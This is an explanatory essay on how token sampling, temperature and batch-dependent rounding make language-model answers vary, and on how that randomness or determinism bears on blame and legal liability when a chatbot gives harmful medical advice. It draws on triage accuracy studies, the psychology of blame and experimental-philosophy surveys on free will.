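# Randomness, determinism and blame for what AI systems do

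## What makes an AI's output random, and what blame consists of

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write by computing a probability for each possible next word and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. People tend to blame an agent more for a harm when the agent seems to have intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers ask whether this randomness changes whom people blame when an AI system does harm, whether it should, and who has to pay.

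In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 descriptions of symptoms that real people had posted online, sending each one ten times in identical words. Two physicians had agreed on how urgent each case was. Two of the descriptions were emergencies, and twenty versions classified both correctly every time. The other two versions were GPT-5 with and without a reasoning stage, which were right in 17 and 18 of 20 runs respectively. All their errors were on the same emergency. For that patient, GPT-5 with reasoning correctly advised going to an emergency room immediately in seven of ten runs, and advised something less urgent in the other three.

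Suppose a user happens to get one of the three bad answers, stays at home and comes to harm. A relative later types in the same description and is told to call 911.

The set included only two emergencies, too few to give a failure rate for GPT-5, and Kopka and colleagues urge caution about these numbers. Variation between runs is fairly common, though. One version, o4-mini-high, classified 20 of the 45 descriptions correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three newer chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, twice each. Physicians judged that both answers would lead the patient to do the same thing for 94.0% of the questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. The researchers point out that a patient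 receives a single answer rather than the average one. Because they used the public websites, where the settings are hidden and can change without notice, they declined to attribute the differences to chance alone. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers ran an AI system's medication review ten times on identical records, and the results were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients.

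404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reported on an Oxford trial with 1,298 participants, in which two users described a brain bleed in very similar words and got opposite advice. The small difference in wording, rather than randomness, may have caused the difference in advice.

### How a model draws its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the procedure apart. From the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

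$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is a token's score, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how varied the draw is. The sum in the denominator covers the whole vocabulary, so each token's probability depends on every token's score.

At one point in the chatbot's answer, the only two candidate tokens are "now", with a score of 2, and "soon", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the formula gives $e^2 \approx 7.39$ for "now" and $e^1 \approx 2.72$ for "soon". Dividing each by their sum, 10.11, yields probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponential is applied, and the split becomes 88% to 12%. A temperature of 2 halves them, and the split becomes 62% to 38%. A company that lowers the temperature makes the software choose the higher-scoring token more often, without changing the model's original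 scores or giving it better information about the patient. The setting still matters if "soon" is the dangerous word, because that word turns up about three times as often at temperature 2 as at 0.5.

The software then picks the next token by chance, which is called sampling. It draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.73, the next token is "now", and otherwise it is "soon". The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. A chance difference in one token therefore changes the text on which all later tokens are based. In a chatbot, this may only change the wording. In an agent, a system that also takes actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund, Hydari and Iqbal show how a few different tokens can lead the system to send a customer's complaint to a human instead of looking up the order. Reasoning traces, the intermediate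 text that some models write before they answer, are generated the same way, so an early difference can affect a long stretch of later text.

### Seeds, and the variation left at temperature zero

The numbers in the draw are seldom random in a physicist's sense. Computers normally get them from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same series, so a sampled answer can be repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal explain that two copies of a model will produce the same output if they start from the same text with the same seed and settings, and their arithmetic is identical. They compute the same probabilities and use the same number from the series, so they pick the same token, and the same happens for every token after it.

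Few users can exploit this. Kopka and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 1 with no seed because those were the defaults. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 requests to each of several commercial models and recorded the default sampling settings as unknown because the providers do not disclose them.

Setting the temperature to zero generally removes the random draw, but it doesn't guarantee the same text on every run. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so software generally takes the highest-scoring token every time instead. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this with a large open model, Qwen3-235B, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A thousand requests at temperature zero for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand were identical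 for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Rounding makes this possible. Computers store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. The order varies because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, the resulting tiny change in their scores can put the other one in front. Many engineers had supposed that the order varies because parts of a graphics chip work in parallel and whichever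 finishes first adds its number first, but Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations that produce a model's scores give exactly the same result when repeated on the same data.

The server is therefore deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but not for a single user, who can neither see nor control the other requests. The lab then rewrote the routines to add in the same order at every batch size, and all thousand texts came out identical. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42.

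Later engineers have reduced the slowdown that deterministic inference causes. LMSYS, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), cut it to about 34% on average in its widely used serving software and let users attach a seed to each request, so that text sampled above temperature zero is repeatable too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42* (2026), let the server run at full speed and, only for requests that need to be repeatable, check the tokens afterward and redo them where necessary. According to *GYROval* (2026), no hosted service guarantees determinism, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Users of some reasoning models cannot set the temperature. In a test reported in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 accepted a temperature of zero but ignored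 it, and two runs reached the same final answer by derivations that differed token by token. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does not support the setting at all.

For questions of blame, where the leftover variation falls matters more than how much of it there is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on several kinds of chip and measured the probabilities instead of the finished text. Rounding noticeably shifted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly changed those close to 0 or 1. The effect is therefore also present above temperature zero, mixed in with the sampling. *M-GATE* (2026) describes the same pattern in models' answers, where the variation that remains at temperature zero is concentrated in the few items for which two options are almost equally likely. Text that changes from run to run at temperature zero is therefore a sign that two options were nearly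 tied at some point, and a developer can find such points by looking for them.

### Four properties that "random" runs together

A system is *deterministic* if the same complete input and state can lead to only one output. It is *predictable* if someone can tell beforehand what it will output, and *controllable* if someone can make it do what they want. It is *reproducible* if an investigator can run it again and get the same output. Arguments about AI and blame often confuse these properties, but real systems can have some of them without the others.

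The corrected server at Thinking Machines Lab was deterministic without being predictable. It returned the same essay on Feynman a thousand times, but nobody could have predicted the essay's text before the first run. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. In the study by Kopka and colleagues, GPT-4.5-preview was sampled at temperature 1 like the other models, yet for each of the 45 descriptions it was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. Anyone who had seen the marks for the first run could have predicted them for the other nine. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* reports that when researchers repeatedly asked chatbots for six lottery numbers out of 49, the answers clustered, so an observer could guess them better than the numbers in a real lottery.

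Someone who has tested the emergency case can predict that roughly three runs in ten will go wrong, but nobody can predict whether the next run will.

An ordinary commercial service at temperature zero is deterministic but not reproducible, at least for outsiders. Its complete input determines its output, but an investigator who repeats a request next week will have it processed in a different batch and can't restore the old one. By contrast, a system that took its random numbers from physical noise and stored them would not be deterministic, but an investigator could reproduce its text by feeding the stored numbers back in, whatever that replay may prove about the original event.

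Removing chance from a system does not put it under control, though control is the property people most often confuse with the absence of chance. GPT-4.5-preview never recommended self-care, so it was consistently wrong on the 13 of the 45 descriptions for which self-care was the right answer. Temperature zero can also make errors more consistent. If the dangerous word in the example above had the higher score, sampling at temperature 1 would give bad advice to 73% of users, and temperature zero would give it to practically all of them. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperature settings across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and found that temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them. A higher temperature did better in the rest, mostly by a small margin. A company can also control a system whose output is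 random. For example, it might block any reply to a certain list of symptoms that doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance. The wording would still vary, but every reply users received about those symptoms would include that instruction.

### Causing, blaming, punishing, paying

Causal responsibility is the judgment that someone or something brought an outcome about. Moral responsibility is being a fit target of praise or blame for an act. Ice on a road can be causally responsible for a crash, but not morally responsible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets aside other senses of the word, such as a duty ("the responsibility to lock up") or a virtue ("a responsible child"), and covers what an agent must know, or be able to know, before it is accountable for something in particular. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention,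 and Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports general agreement that a definition has to combine causality, some notion of blameworthiness, and intention. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, requires more of the agent, which must be able to endorse its acts, revise them and answer for them. He excludes language models by that standard and does not count a random draw among tokens as a choice.

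Blame is a negative moral judgment directed at an agent for an event. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes it from anger and from judging an act wrong. People can be angry at the weather, but they cannot sensibly blame it. They can also judge an act wrong without blaming the person who did it. They don't have to justify that judgment, whereas someone who blames a person owes others a justification, such as that the person caused the harm, meant it, or could have prevented it. Psychologists can measure blame in this sense, but surveys alone cannot settle moral responsibility, which concerns whom it is right to blame.

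To punish is to impose a hardship on someone for a wrong. Criminal lawyers commonly hold that a court may punish only the blameworthy, and that only a person at fault is blameworthy. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) treats this fault principle as the most canonical in criminal law but argues that it is false.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it, and it can exist with little blame or none. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. A victim has lost $100,000, and the jury finds the victim 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. People can also blame an AI system for harm even though it cannot be liable. Current tort law does not recognise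 an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can sue one or assign it a legally relevant share of the fault.

To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the defendant had a duty and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the connection was close enough to count legally. Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors to test this last requirement by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Duty, cause and foreseeability are also steps in reaching ordinary moral blame, and this overlap between the definitions matters for chance.

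### The path to blame in the emergency case

Malle and colleagues describe blame as a judgment that people reach in steps. An observer notices that an event violated a norm, works out whether an agent caused it, and decides whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer weighs the agent's reasons. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event and was able to. People follow this order by default but skip ahead when they can. When they hear of a school shooting, for example, they conclude at once that the shooter caused the harm, intended it and had no excuse. Other psychologists think that people weigh all the criteria together. Much of the evidence that Malle and colleagues review concerns single steps, and there is least evidence on duty, which experimenters have usually held constant. They also built the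 model for blame between people, so applying it to a chatbot extends it, though Nguyen and colleagues have done so for harms from generative AI.

In the emergency case, the violation is that the chatbot advised a patient in danger to wait. That advice is equally bad whether the chatbot gives it in three runs out of ten or in all of them.

The next step is to identify an agent who caused the outcome. The random number drawn was part of the cause, since a different number would have produced a different answer, but only an agent can be blamed. The candidates are the company that built the chatbot and set its temperature, the user who asked once and relied on the answer, and perhaps the chatbot. Malle and colleagues require that a morally eligible agent be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Observers who think a chatbot can do this may still consider it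 at the next step, while others will rule it out. A candidate needs only a small causal share to remain under consideration.

Intent is the first step at which randomness could change how much people blame an AI. According to Malle and colleagues, people call an act intentional when they see desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness in it. An answer that reverses on the next run counts against skill, because the chatbot did not produce it reliably. An observer might therefore conclude that the bad advice was a fluke. Another might think the chatbot chose among several open options. The model of blame does not predict which reaction people will have, so finding out takes experiments.

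Whether the company acted intentionally depends on which event the observer is judging. Its engineers turned sampling on deliberately, but they did not intend this patient to stay at home. If the observer judges the decision to sample, the path leads to the company's reasons. Some are respectable, since text written without sampling can become repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal note, and a temperature above zero sometimes gives more accurate answers. It is less clear whether such reasons justify sampling the word that determines whether a patient is told to go to hospital. If the observer judges the bad advice itself, which was unintentional, the path leads to duty and capacity. Duty depends on role rather than chance, and the review by Malle and colleagues includes evidence that people hold those in higher positions to stronger obligations.

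Capacity has a mental side, foreseeability, and the two levels of predictability give different results here. The company could not have foreseen this answer to this user, but with a little testing it could have foreseen that some users with these symptoms would get such an answer. If a chatbot fails on a question in three runs out of ten, ten test runs have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure. If it fails once in a thousand runs, ten runs have only about a 1% chance of showing a failure, and the company has a stronger claim that it could not have known. The user is less able to foresee the problem, since nothing in one answer shows that the next would have been different.

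People blame those who foresaw a harm, or could have, more than those who could not. In three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants also judged that an actor with relevant knowledge had done more to cause an outcome than an ignorant actor who did the same thing, because knowledge made it easier to imagine how the actor could have prevented the outcome. If that carries over to companies, test results in a company's files would lead people to see it as more of a cause of the harm as well as more to blame, and the steps of the path are less separate than the diagram suggests.

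Capacity also depends on whether the agent could have prevented the error. Setting the temperature to zero is not a reliable way to do this, because it does not remove all variation and may make the system repeat the wrong answer. Asking the same question several times and combining the answers works better. Kopka and colleagues tried several rules for combining the ten answers. Taking the majority answer would have given the right instruction in the emergency case, and across all 22 versions it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Taking the most urgent answer would also have worked, but it lowered accuracy by an average of six points because the chatbots already send too many people to the doctor. Either rule needs ten times the computing. A second request by the user would have needed less, and had about a seven in ten chance of returning the right instruction, but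 the user would then have had two contradictory answers and no way to tell which to trust.

Alternatives of this kind affect blame when people think of them. In one experiment that Malle and colleagues describe, participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers had drawn attention to the possibility of putting on seat belts. The relative who repeats the question in the emergency case does something similar, because the second answer shows that a safe outcome was possible. People might then put more blame on the company, which could have run the question ten times before replying, or on the patient, who could have asked twice.

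## Whether people think determinism excuses human wrongdoers

A deterministic chatbot could not have given the patient a different answer in the same circumstances. Philosophers have long argued about whether the same fact would excuse a person. For them, determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including people's decisions. Compatibilists think people could still act freely and deserve blame if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree.

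Since the 2000s, experimental philosophers have surveyed people with no training in philosophy about whether determinism excuses wrongdoers. The answers show how ordinary people react when they learn that a wrongdoer's act was determined, though they cannot settle whether determinism is in fact an excuse. Those reactions are worth knowing before considering cases where the wrongdoer is a machine.

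### Two sets of surveys, two answers

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, gave undergraduates a short written case about a supercomputer that uses every law of nature and the complete state of the world to make predictions. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a particular bank in 2195, and he does. Of the students asked about free will, 76% said that Jeremy acted freely. Only 18 students were asked about blame, and 15 of them (83%) said he was blameworthy.

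These students may have noticed that the robbery was predictable but not that it was determined. The researchers therefore wrote a second vignette, set in a world where genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. In it, identical twins grow up in different families and each finds a wallet. Fred, whose family is selfish, keeps the wallet he finds, while Barney, whose family is kind, returns his. Again 76% said that both men acted freely, and 60% blamed Fred.

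*Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (Nahmias, Morris and colleagues, 2006) added a vignette that made determinism more obvious, adapted from a thought experiment about whether chance would make a decision any freer. In the vignette, a universe starts repeatedly from the same conditions, under the same laws, and every time a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace at the same moment. The researchers excluded anyone who did not accept that Jill's decision is always the same. Of the rest, 66% said she decided of her own free will and 77% said it would be fair to blame her.

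Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got the opposite answer when their question didn't mention a particular wrongdoer. Their students read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and Universe B, where human decisions are the one exception. Over 90% thought our universe was more like B. The researchers then asked some of them whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, an inhabitant of Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In this group, 72% said Bill was fully responsible. When the researchers cut Bill's story to a single sentence, the figure was 50%, still far above the 14% who said yes to the general question.

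The gap also appears outside Utah, where Nichols and Knobe surveyed students. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews later work in which between 63% and 75% of participants in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia denied responsibility when asked in the abstract. A 20-country survey used a story much like Bill's, and participants generally blamed the wrongdoer.

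People who blame someone over an AI system usually have a particular harm in mind, so the answers about Jeremy, Jill and Bill should be a better guide than the answers to abstract questions. But this is true only if the answers mean what they appear to mean, and researchers have disputed how to interpret both kinds.

### Whether emotion distorts the answer

To explain the answers about Bill, Nichols and Knobe proposed that most people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, but that a strong emotional reaction to a murderer prevents them from applying it. They tested this with two equally concrete cases, a serial rapist and a less upsetting wrongdoer, a habitual tax cheat. 64% of participants thought the rapist could be fully responsible in the determined universe, but only 23% thought so of the tax cheat. In Universe B the figures were 95% and 89%, so participants were not generally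 reluctant to blame tax cheats.

The result shows that the type of crime affects people's judgments, but not that emotion distorts them. Nichols and Knobe also considered that emotion may be part of how people normally judge responsibility, in which case people's answer about the rapist would reflect their real view. They thought this less likely because it does not easily explain why people excuse the tax cheat in a deterministic world.

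Later evidence suggests that emotion has only a small effect. Inarimori and colleagues describe a study of patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotional reactions. If outrage caused the blame in concrete cases, these patients should have blamed less, but they too held the wrongdoer responsible. A meta-analysis of 30 studies, most of them unpublished, also found that the stories' emotional content made relatively little difference. Outrage is also unlikely to explain why, in the first surveys by Nahmias and colleagues, 79% of students said that Jeremy acted freely when he went jogging.

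### Bypassing

Other researchers suspect that the abstract answers reflect a misunderstanding of determinism. If someone in a determined universe orders French fries because he likes them, earlier events caused him to like them, but his liking them still caused the order. If he had wanted a salad, he would have ordered one. Some participants take determinism to mean that he would have ended up with fries whatever he wanted. Philosophers call this mistake bypassing, because it assumes that the causes of an action go around the person's thoughts and wishes. Compatibilists also excuse people whose wishes have no effect on what they do, so a participant who excuses everyone in Universe A for this reason has not sided with the incompatibilists.

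Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray tested the idea by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as "what a person wants has no effect on what they do." According to Inarimori and colleagues, the more participants agreed, the less responsibility and free will they granted, with a strong correlation of about −0.73. Participants also agreed much more often after the abstract vignettes. This would explain the gap, since in the story of Bill a man's desires lead to his crime, while the abstract question doesn't mention anyone's desires.

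A correlation does not show which judgment comes first. David Rose and Shaun Nichols argued that people first decide that nobody in a determined universe is free, and conclude from this that thoughts and wishes do nothing there. When they compared the two causal orders statistically, the order they proposed fitted the data better. Murray and Nahmias then rewrote the vignettes to make clear that determinism does not involve bypassing. In the abstract cases, people agreed less with the bypassing statements and judged the agents more responsible. This is better evidence than a model fitted to correlations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too, although new wording can also change other beliefs. In another study, responses to abstract and concrete cases still differed after the researcher had allowed for bypassing. Florian Cova, a philosopher at the University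 of Geneva, replied that imperfect survey questions would leave such a difference even if bypassing fully explained it.

### Intrusion

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a wrongdoer because they have not accepted that his actions were determined. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues call this intrusion, because people bring a belief in an open future into a story that rules one out. They asked readers of the supercomputer story how likely Jeremy was to do something other than what the computer predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, where the only correct answer was 0. In the concrete scenarios, 79% of participants said that the agent acted freely, but only 27% both said so and put the chance at zero. In a later study that used Universe A, 67% endorsed at least one statement implying that a decision could have gone differently with everything before it unchanged. Those who endorsed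 such statements assigned more blame.

If intrusion is that common, many of the people who blamed Jeremy did not think his actions were fully determined. But intrusion cannot explain why people blame Bill and yet deny responsibility in the abstract, because, as Inarimori and colleagues point out, intrusion in stories about humans was more frequent in the abstract versions, where fewer people attributed responsibility. The test with the scale is also strict, since a participant who gave Jeremy even a 1% chance of not doing what the computer predicted failed it.

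### Testing the comprehension tests

By 2023 the reported error rates were so high that Nadelhoffer and colleagues thought the surveys could no longer inform the debate on free will. In one of their studies, 57% of participants failed the test for intrusion, 91% failed the one for bypassing and 90% failed the one for fatalism, the belief that an event had to happen no matter what came before it. In *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, Cova and Martinez (2024) noticed that these figures are hard to reconcile, because a fatalist thinks the act was bound to happen, while someone who makes the intrusion error thinks it might not have. At least 47% of the participants must have made both errors, which suggests that many misread the questions or did not read them.

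Cova and Martinez ran one survey at the same time on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the recruitment site the earlier researchers had used. On Mechanical Turk, 55% of those who read about Jeremy's robbery said he deserved praise for it, and 88% said he deserved blame. Fewer than a quarter of the Mechanical Turk participants passed the intrusion test, compared with about three quarters on Prolific. In another Prolific study, participants judged a woman choosing a dessert, a cat choosing a basket and lightning striking a tree, all in Universe A. Between 28% and 30% failed the intrusion test in each case. If a special belief in human freedom caused people to fail, failures should have been more common for the woman than for the lightning.

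For their last study, Cova and Martinez wrote a new description of a determined universe. In it, a person in a given state of mind can act in only one way, but would have acted differently with other beliefs, preferences or values. Of the 262 participants, about half read that Jeremy robs a bank and the rest that he saves a drowning child. Participants then took three tests of whether they understood determinism. One used intrusion statements and another used a general questionnaire about determinism. In the third, participants judged whether a time traveller who watched the decision hundreds of times would ever see Jeremy decide differently. The table gives the share of participants who answered above the midpoint of the scale.

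| Participants included | Number | Blame for the robbery | Praise for the rescue | Free will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 262 | 83.9% | 87.2% | 66.0% |
| Passed all three tests | 145 | 77.5% | 83.8% | 53.1% |
| Also rejected bypassing | 94 | 83.0% | 87.8% | 59.6% |

About 80% of the people who passed every test of whether they understood determinism still held Jeremy responsible, taking blame and praise together, so misunderstanding does not explain why people blame a wrongdoer whose actions are determined. Misunderstanding may even have lowered the figures in two of Cova and Martinez's earlier studies, which used Nichols and Knobe's description of Universe A. In one, 50.5% of participants blamed Jeremy for his robbery, and in the other, 64.2% of the Prolific participants did. Comparing these figures with the 83.9% under the new description is rough because the samples were separate,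 but the new description differs mainly in spelling out that Jeremy's own state of mind leads to what he does.

The 86% who denied responsibility in the abstract in 2007 now seem less likely to have been convinced incompatibilists. When Cova and Martinez repeated that survey, only 28.9% of those asked the abstract question about Universe A rejected the bypassing statements, compared with 65.0% of those who read about Bill. They did not ask the abstract question again with their new description, so nobody knows how many people would still deny responsibility after reading it. They conclude that the existing tests cannot show how many participants in the older surveys understood determinism.

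Joshua Knobe objects to improving the vignettes until the strange answers go away. He argues in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) that these answers are what people really believe. They think that someone in a determined universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Samuel Murray, who has worked with Nadelhoffer, replied below the post that participants also agree with statements that contradict one another, and probably have no concept of determinism. Whoever is right, the wording has a large effect. People often excuse the agent when they read only that earlier events caused everything, but most blame the agent when they read that the agent's own wishes were among the causes.

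### What this predicts for machines

If people excuse wrongdoers because they think determinism bypasses thoughts and wishes, the word "deterministic" should reduce blame more for a machine than for a person. For example, adding it to a story about bad medical advice should reduce blame for a chatbot more than for a nurse who gave the same advice. Bill's desires are plain from his story, and they give readers a reason to keep blaming him whatever they have heard about Universe A. A chatbot that tells a patient to wait has no obvious desire to do so, and many people doubt that it has desires at all. When they hear that it is deterministic, they may conclude that nothing in it made a decision.

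One finding counts against this prediction. According to Knobe, people who say that a human's actions in a determined universe would not depend on beliefs and values also say that a computer's output there would still depend on its data and code. They seem to expect a computer to be determined, and Cova and Martinez mention that participants in a study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues made far fewer intrusion errors about a robot than about a human. People might therefore learn nothing new from hearing that a chatbot is determined. Those who never thought that the chatbot had wishes would hardly have blamed it to begin with, so hearing this could not lower their blame much. The prediction is most plausible for people who half believe that a chatbot thinks.

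A machine also has a maker, which gives people a separate reason to excuse it. When Nahmias and colleagues tried out stories in which someone manipulates a person's brain to make him deliberate and act in a certain way, almost everyone said that he was neither free nor responsible, although most had blamed Jeremy. A company that trains a chatbot and sets its temperature is more like the manipulator than like the laws of nature. If people blame a chatbot less when it is described as "deterministic", that may be because they think of the programmers when they read the word. An experimenter would have to ask about the company as well to find out.

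## Whether random behaviour makes a machine seem to choose freely

Sampling could make people blame a chatbot more if its varying answers look like choices. Psychologists and philosophers have tested parts of this idea, mostly using imaginary creatures and robots. Some showed participants either random or repetitive behaviour, while others described how a machine worked and asked whether it had free will.

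### Key presses and animated aliens

Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, proposed that people treat any sign that an action could have gone differently as a sign of free choice, even if only chance could have made it go differently. They first tested this with people's own actions, in an online experiment with 249 volunteers from a Harvard participant pool. In each of 100 rounds, the computer showed a P or a Q and participants pressed the matching key. For one group the letters strictly alternated, and for the other the computer picked each letter at random, so neither group chose the letters. Participants then rated four statements on a five-point scale, including that they had chosen the keys freely and that they could have pressed a different one. The random group averaged 3.81 and the alternating group 3.41.

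Random letters are harder to keep up with, so the task may simply have felt different. Participants took about 470 milliseconds to respond to random letters and 372 to alternating ones. To deal with this, Ebert and Wegner gave some participants a preview such as "I'll press P" shortly before each letter. With previews, the two groups responded about equally fast, but the random group still felt freer (3.72 versus 3.26). The effect was no stronger in people who believed in free will than in people who doubted it.

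The second experiment was about other agents. Ebert and Wegner asked 299 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine that scientists had found life on another planet, and showed them videos of two "aliens", which were small coloured triangles. In each of seven rounds, both aliens took three steps forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests, and differed only in the order of these nine actions. The deterministic alien repeated the same order every round, while the random alien followed a newly shuffled order each time.

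After each video, participants rated ten statements about whether the alien was choosing its behaviour. For the first alien they saw, the average rating was 3.36 if the alien behaved randomly and 2.76 if it behaved deterministically. The random alien also seemed more thoughtful, but not significantly more alive, conscious, intentional or competent.

These participants may not have been mistaken, since they didn't know what caused the aliens to move, and a creature that chooses freely might well be less repetitive. In Experiment 2b, Ebert and Wegner therefore told participants that the aliens could travel only on flat ground, which appeared as a white path through rougher terrain. The path covered exactly the places the alien would visit, so participants could see from the start everywhere it would go. The random alien scored 3.26 and the deterministic one 2.67, almost the same gap as before.

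Ebert and Wegner conclude that people still credited the random alien with a freedom it did not have. But the path limited only where the alien could go, so a viewer could reasonably think it was still choosing when to turn and rest. The key-press experiment is better evidence of a mistake, because the computer dictated every press.

Two of the ten statements were about blame rather than choice. One was that the alien would be responsible if its behaviour harmed somebody, and the other was that it couldn't help what it did and shouldn't be punished for such harm. The random alien scored higher on these two items in the original version (3.24 against 2.82), but the scores were nearly equal in Experiment 2b (3.03 and 3.00), even though the effect on perceived choice appeared in both versions. In Experiment 2b the two items also formed a separate factor in the statistical analysis, which suggests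 that participants partly distinguished responsibility from choice. However, only 91 participants remained after exclusions, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the margin of error on the responsibility gap at about 0.4 points either way. The experiment therefore does not clearly rule out a gap as large as the original one.

Ebert and Wegner call their effects modest and think a random act looks free only if it also makes sense in its context, as when someone picks one of two equally attractive options. A chatbot that varies between two good ways of putting the same advice meets this condition. One that tells a patient in an emergency to wait probably does not, because an observer who knows the right answer will see an error.

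They also expect that deterministic behaviour could look free if it were complex enough. Viewers of the videos reacted to the pattern they could see, and the deterministic alien's pattern was obvious. A chatbot at temperature zero writes text that nobody can predict, so to someone who only reads its answers it might look as free as a chatbot that samples its words at random.

### Machines that could act differently each time

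*Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) reports experiments in which participants read about a machine but did not see it behave. In the story, scientists in another world had built a humanoid machine that behaved almost exactly like a human being. In one version the machine was deterministic, so it would do exactly the same thing every time it received exactly the same inputs. In the other version it was indeterministic and could behave differently each time. This is close to the difference between the corrected server at Thinking Machines Lab and a chatbot that samples its words.

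The researchers first asked whether the humanoid was likely to have a conscious mental life. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 2.54 for the deterministic humanoid and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. The question mentioned conscious decisions, which might have caused the gap, so they repeated the study, asking only about seeing colours and feeling emotions. The averages were then 2.71 and 3.98.

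In two other versions of the story, which didn't mention determinism, the scientists knew in detail how the machine worked. In one, they could usually predict what it would do and could often set up situations to make it do what they wanted. In the other, they could do neither. This difference had no significant effect on ratings of consciousness, which averaged 3.22 for the controllable machine and 3.72 for the uncontrollable one.

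Björnsson and Shepherd added statements about free will, choice and moral responsibility to their third study, in which 300 people each read about one of the four machines. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| Humanoid machine | Deliberates and chooses | Has free will | Is morally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.33 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Indeterministic | 4.06 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
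| Predictable and controllable | 3.59 | 2.91 | 3.27 |
| Unpredictable and uncontrollable | 4.26 | 3.90 | 3.51 |

The indeterministic machine scored significantly higher than the deterministic one on all three statements, which covered choice, free will and moral responsibility. The machine that its makers could not predict scored significantly higher than the predictable one on choice and free will, but hardly differed from it on moral responsibility. People can therefore credit a machine with more free will without holding it more responsible. The published figures are compatible with a real difference in responsibility of up to about 0.8 points between the predictable and unpredictable machines, but not with one as large as the 1.27-point difference between the deterministic and indeterministic machines.

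The contrast matters because developers can tell people either that a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time or that they cannot predict what it will write. The two descriptions often go together, but on this evidence the first is more likely to affect whether people hold the chatbot responsible.

It is less clear whether randomness raises ratings of responsibility or determinism lowers them. Three of the four machines scored between 3.27 and 3.51 on responsibility, and the deterministic one scored far lower. This looks more like an effect of determinism than of randomness. Björnsson and Shepherd did not include a machine described without any mention of determinism or randomness, so the comparison can't settle the matter. If determinism does lower the ratings, telling people that a chatbot is deterministic may reduce blame, while telling them that it samples its words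 may not increase it. All four machines scored below the neutral point on responsibility, so on average participants leaned against holding any of them responsible.

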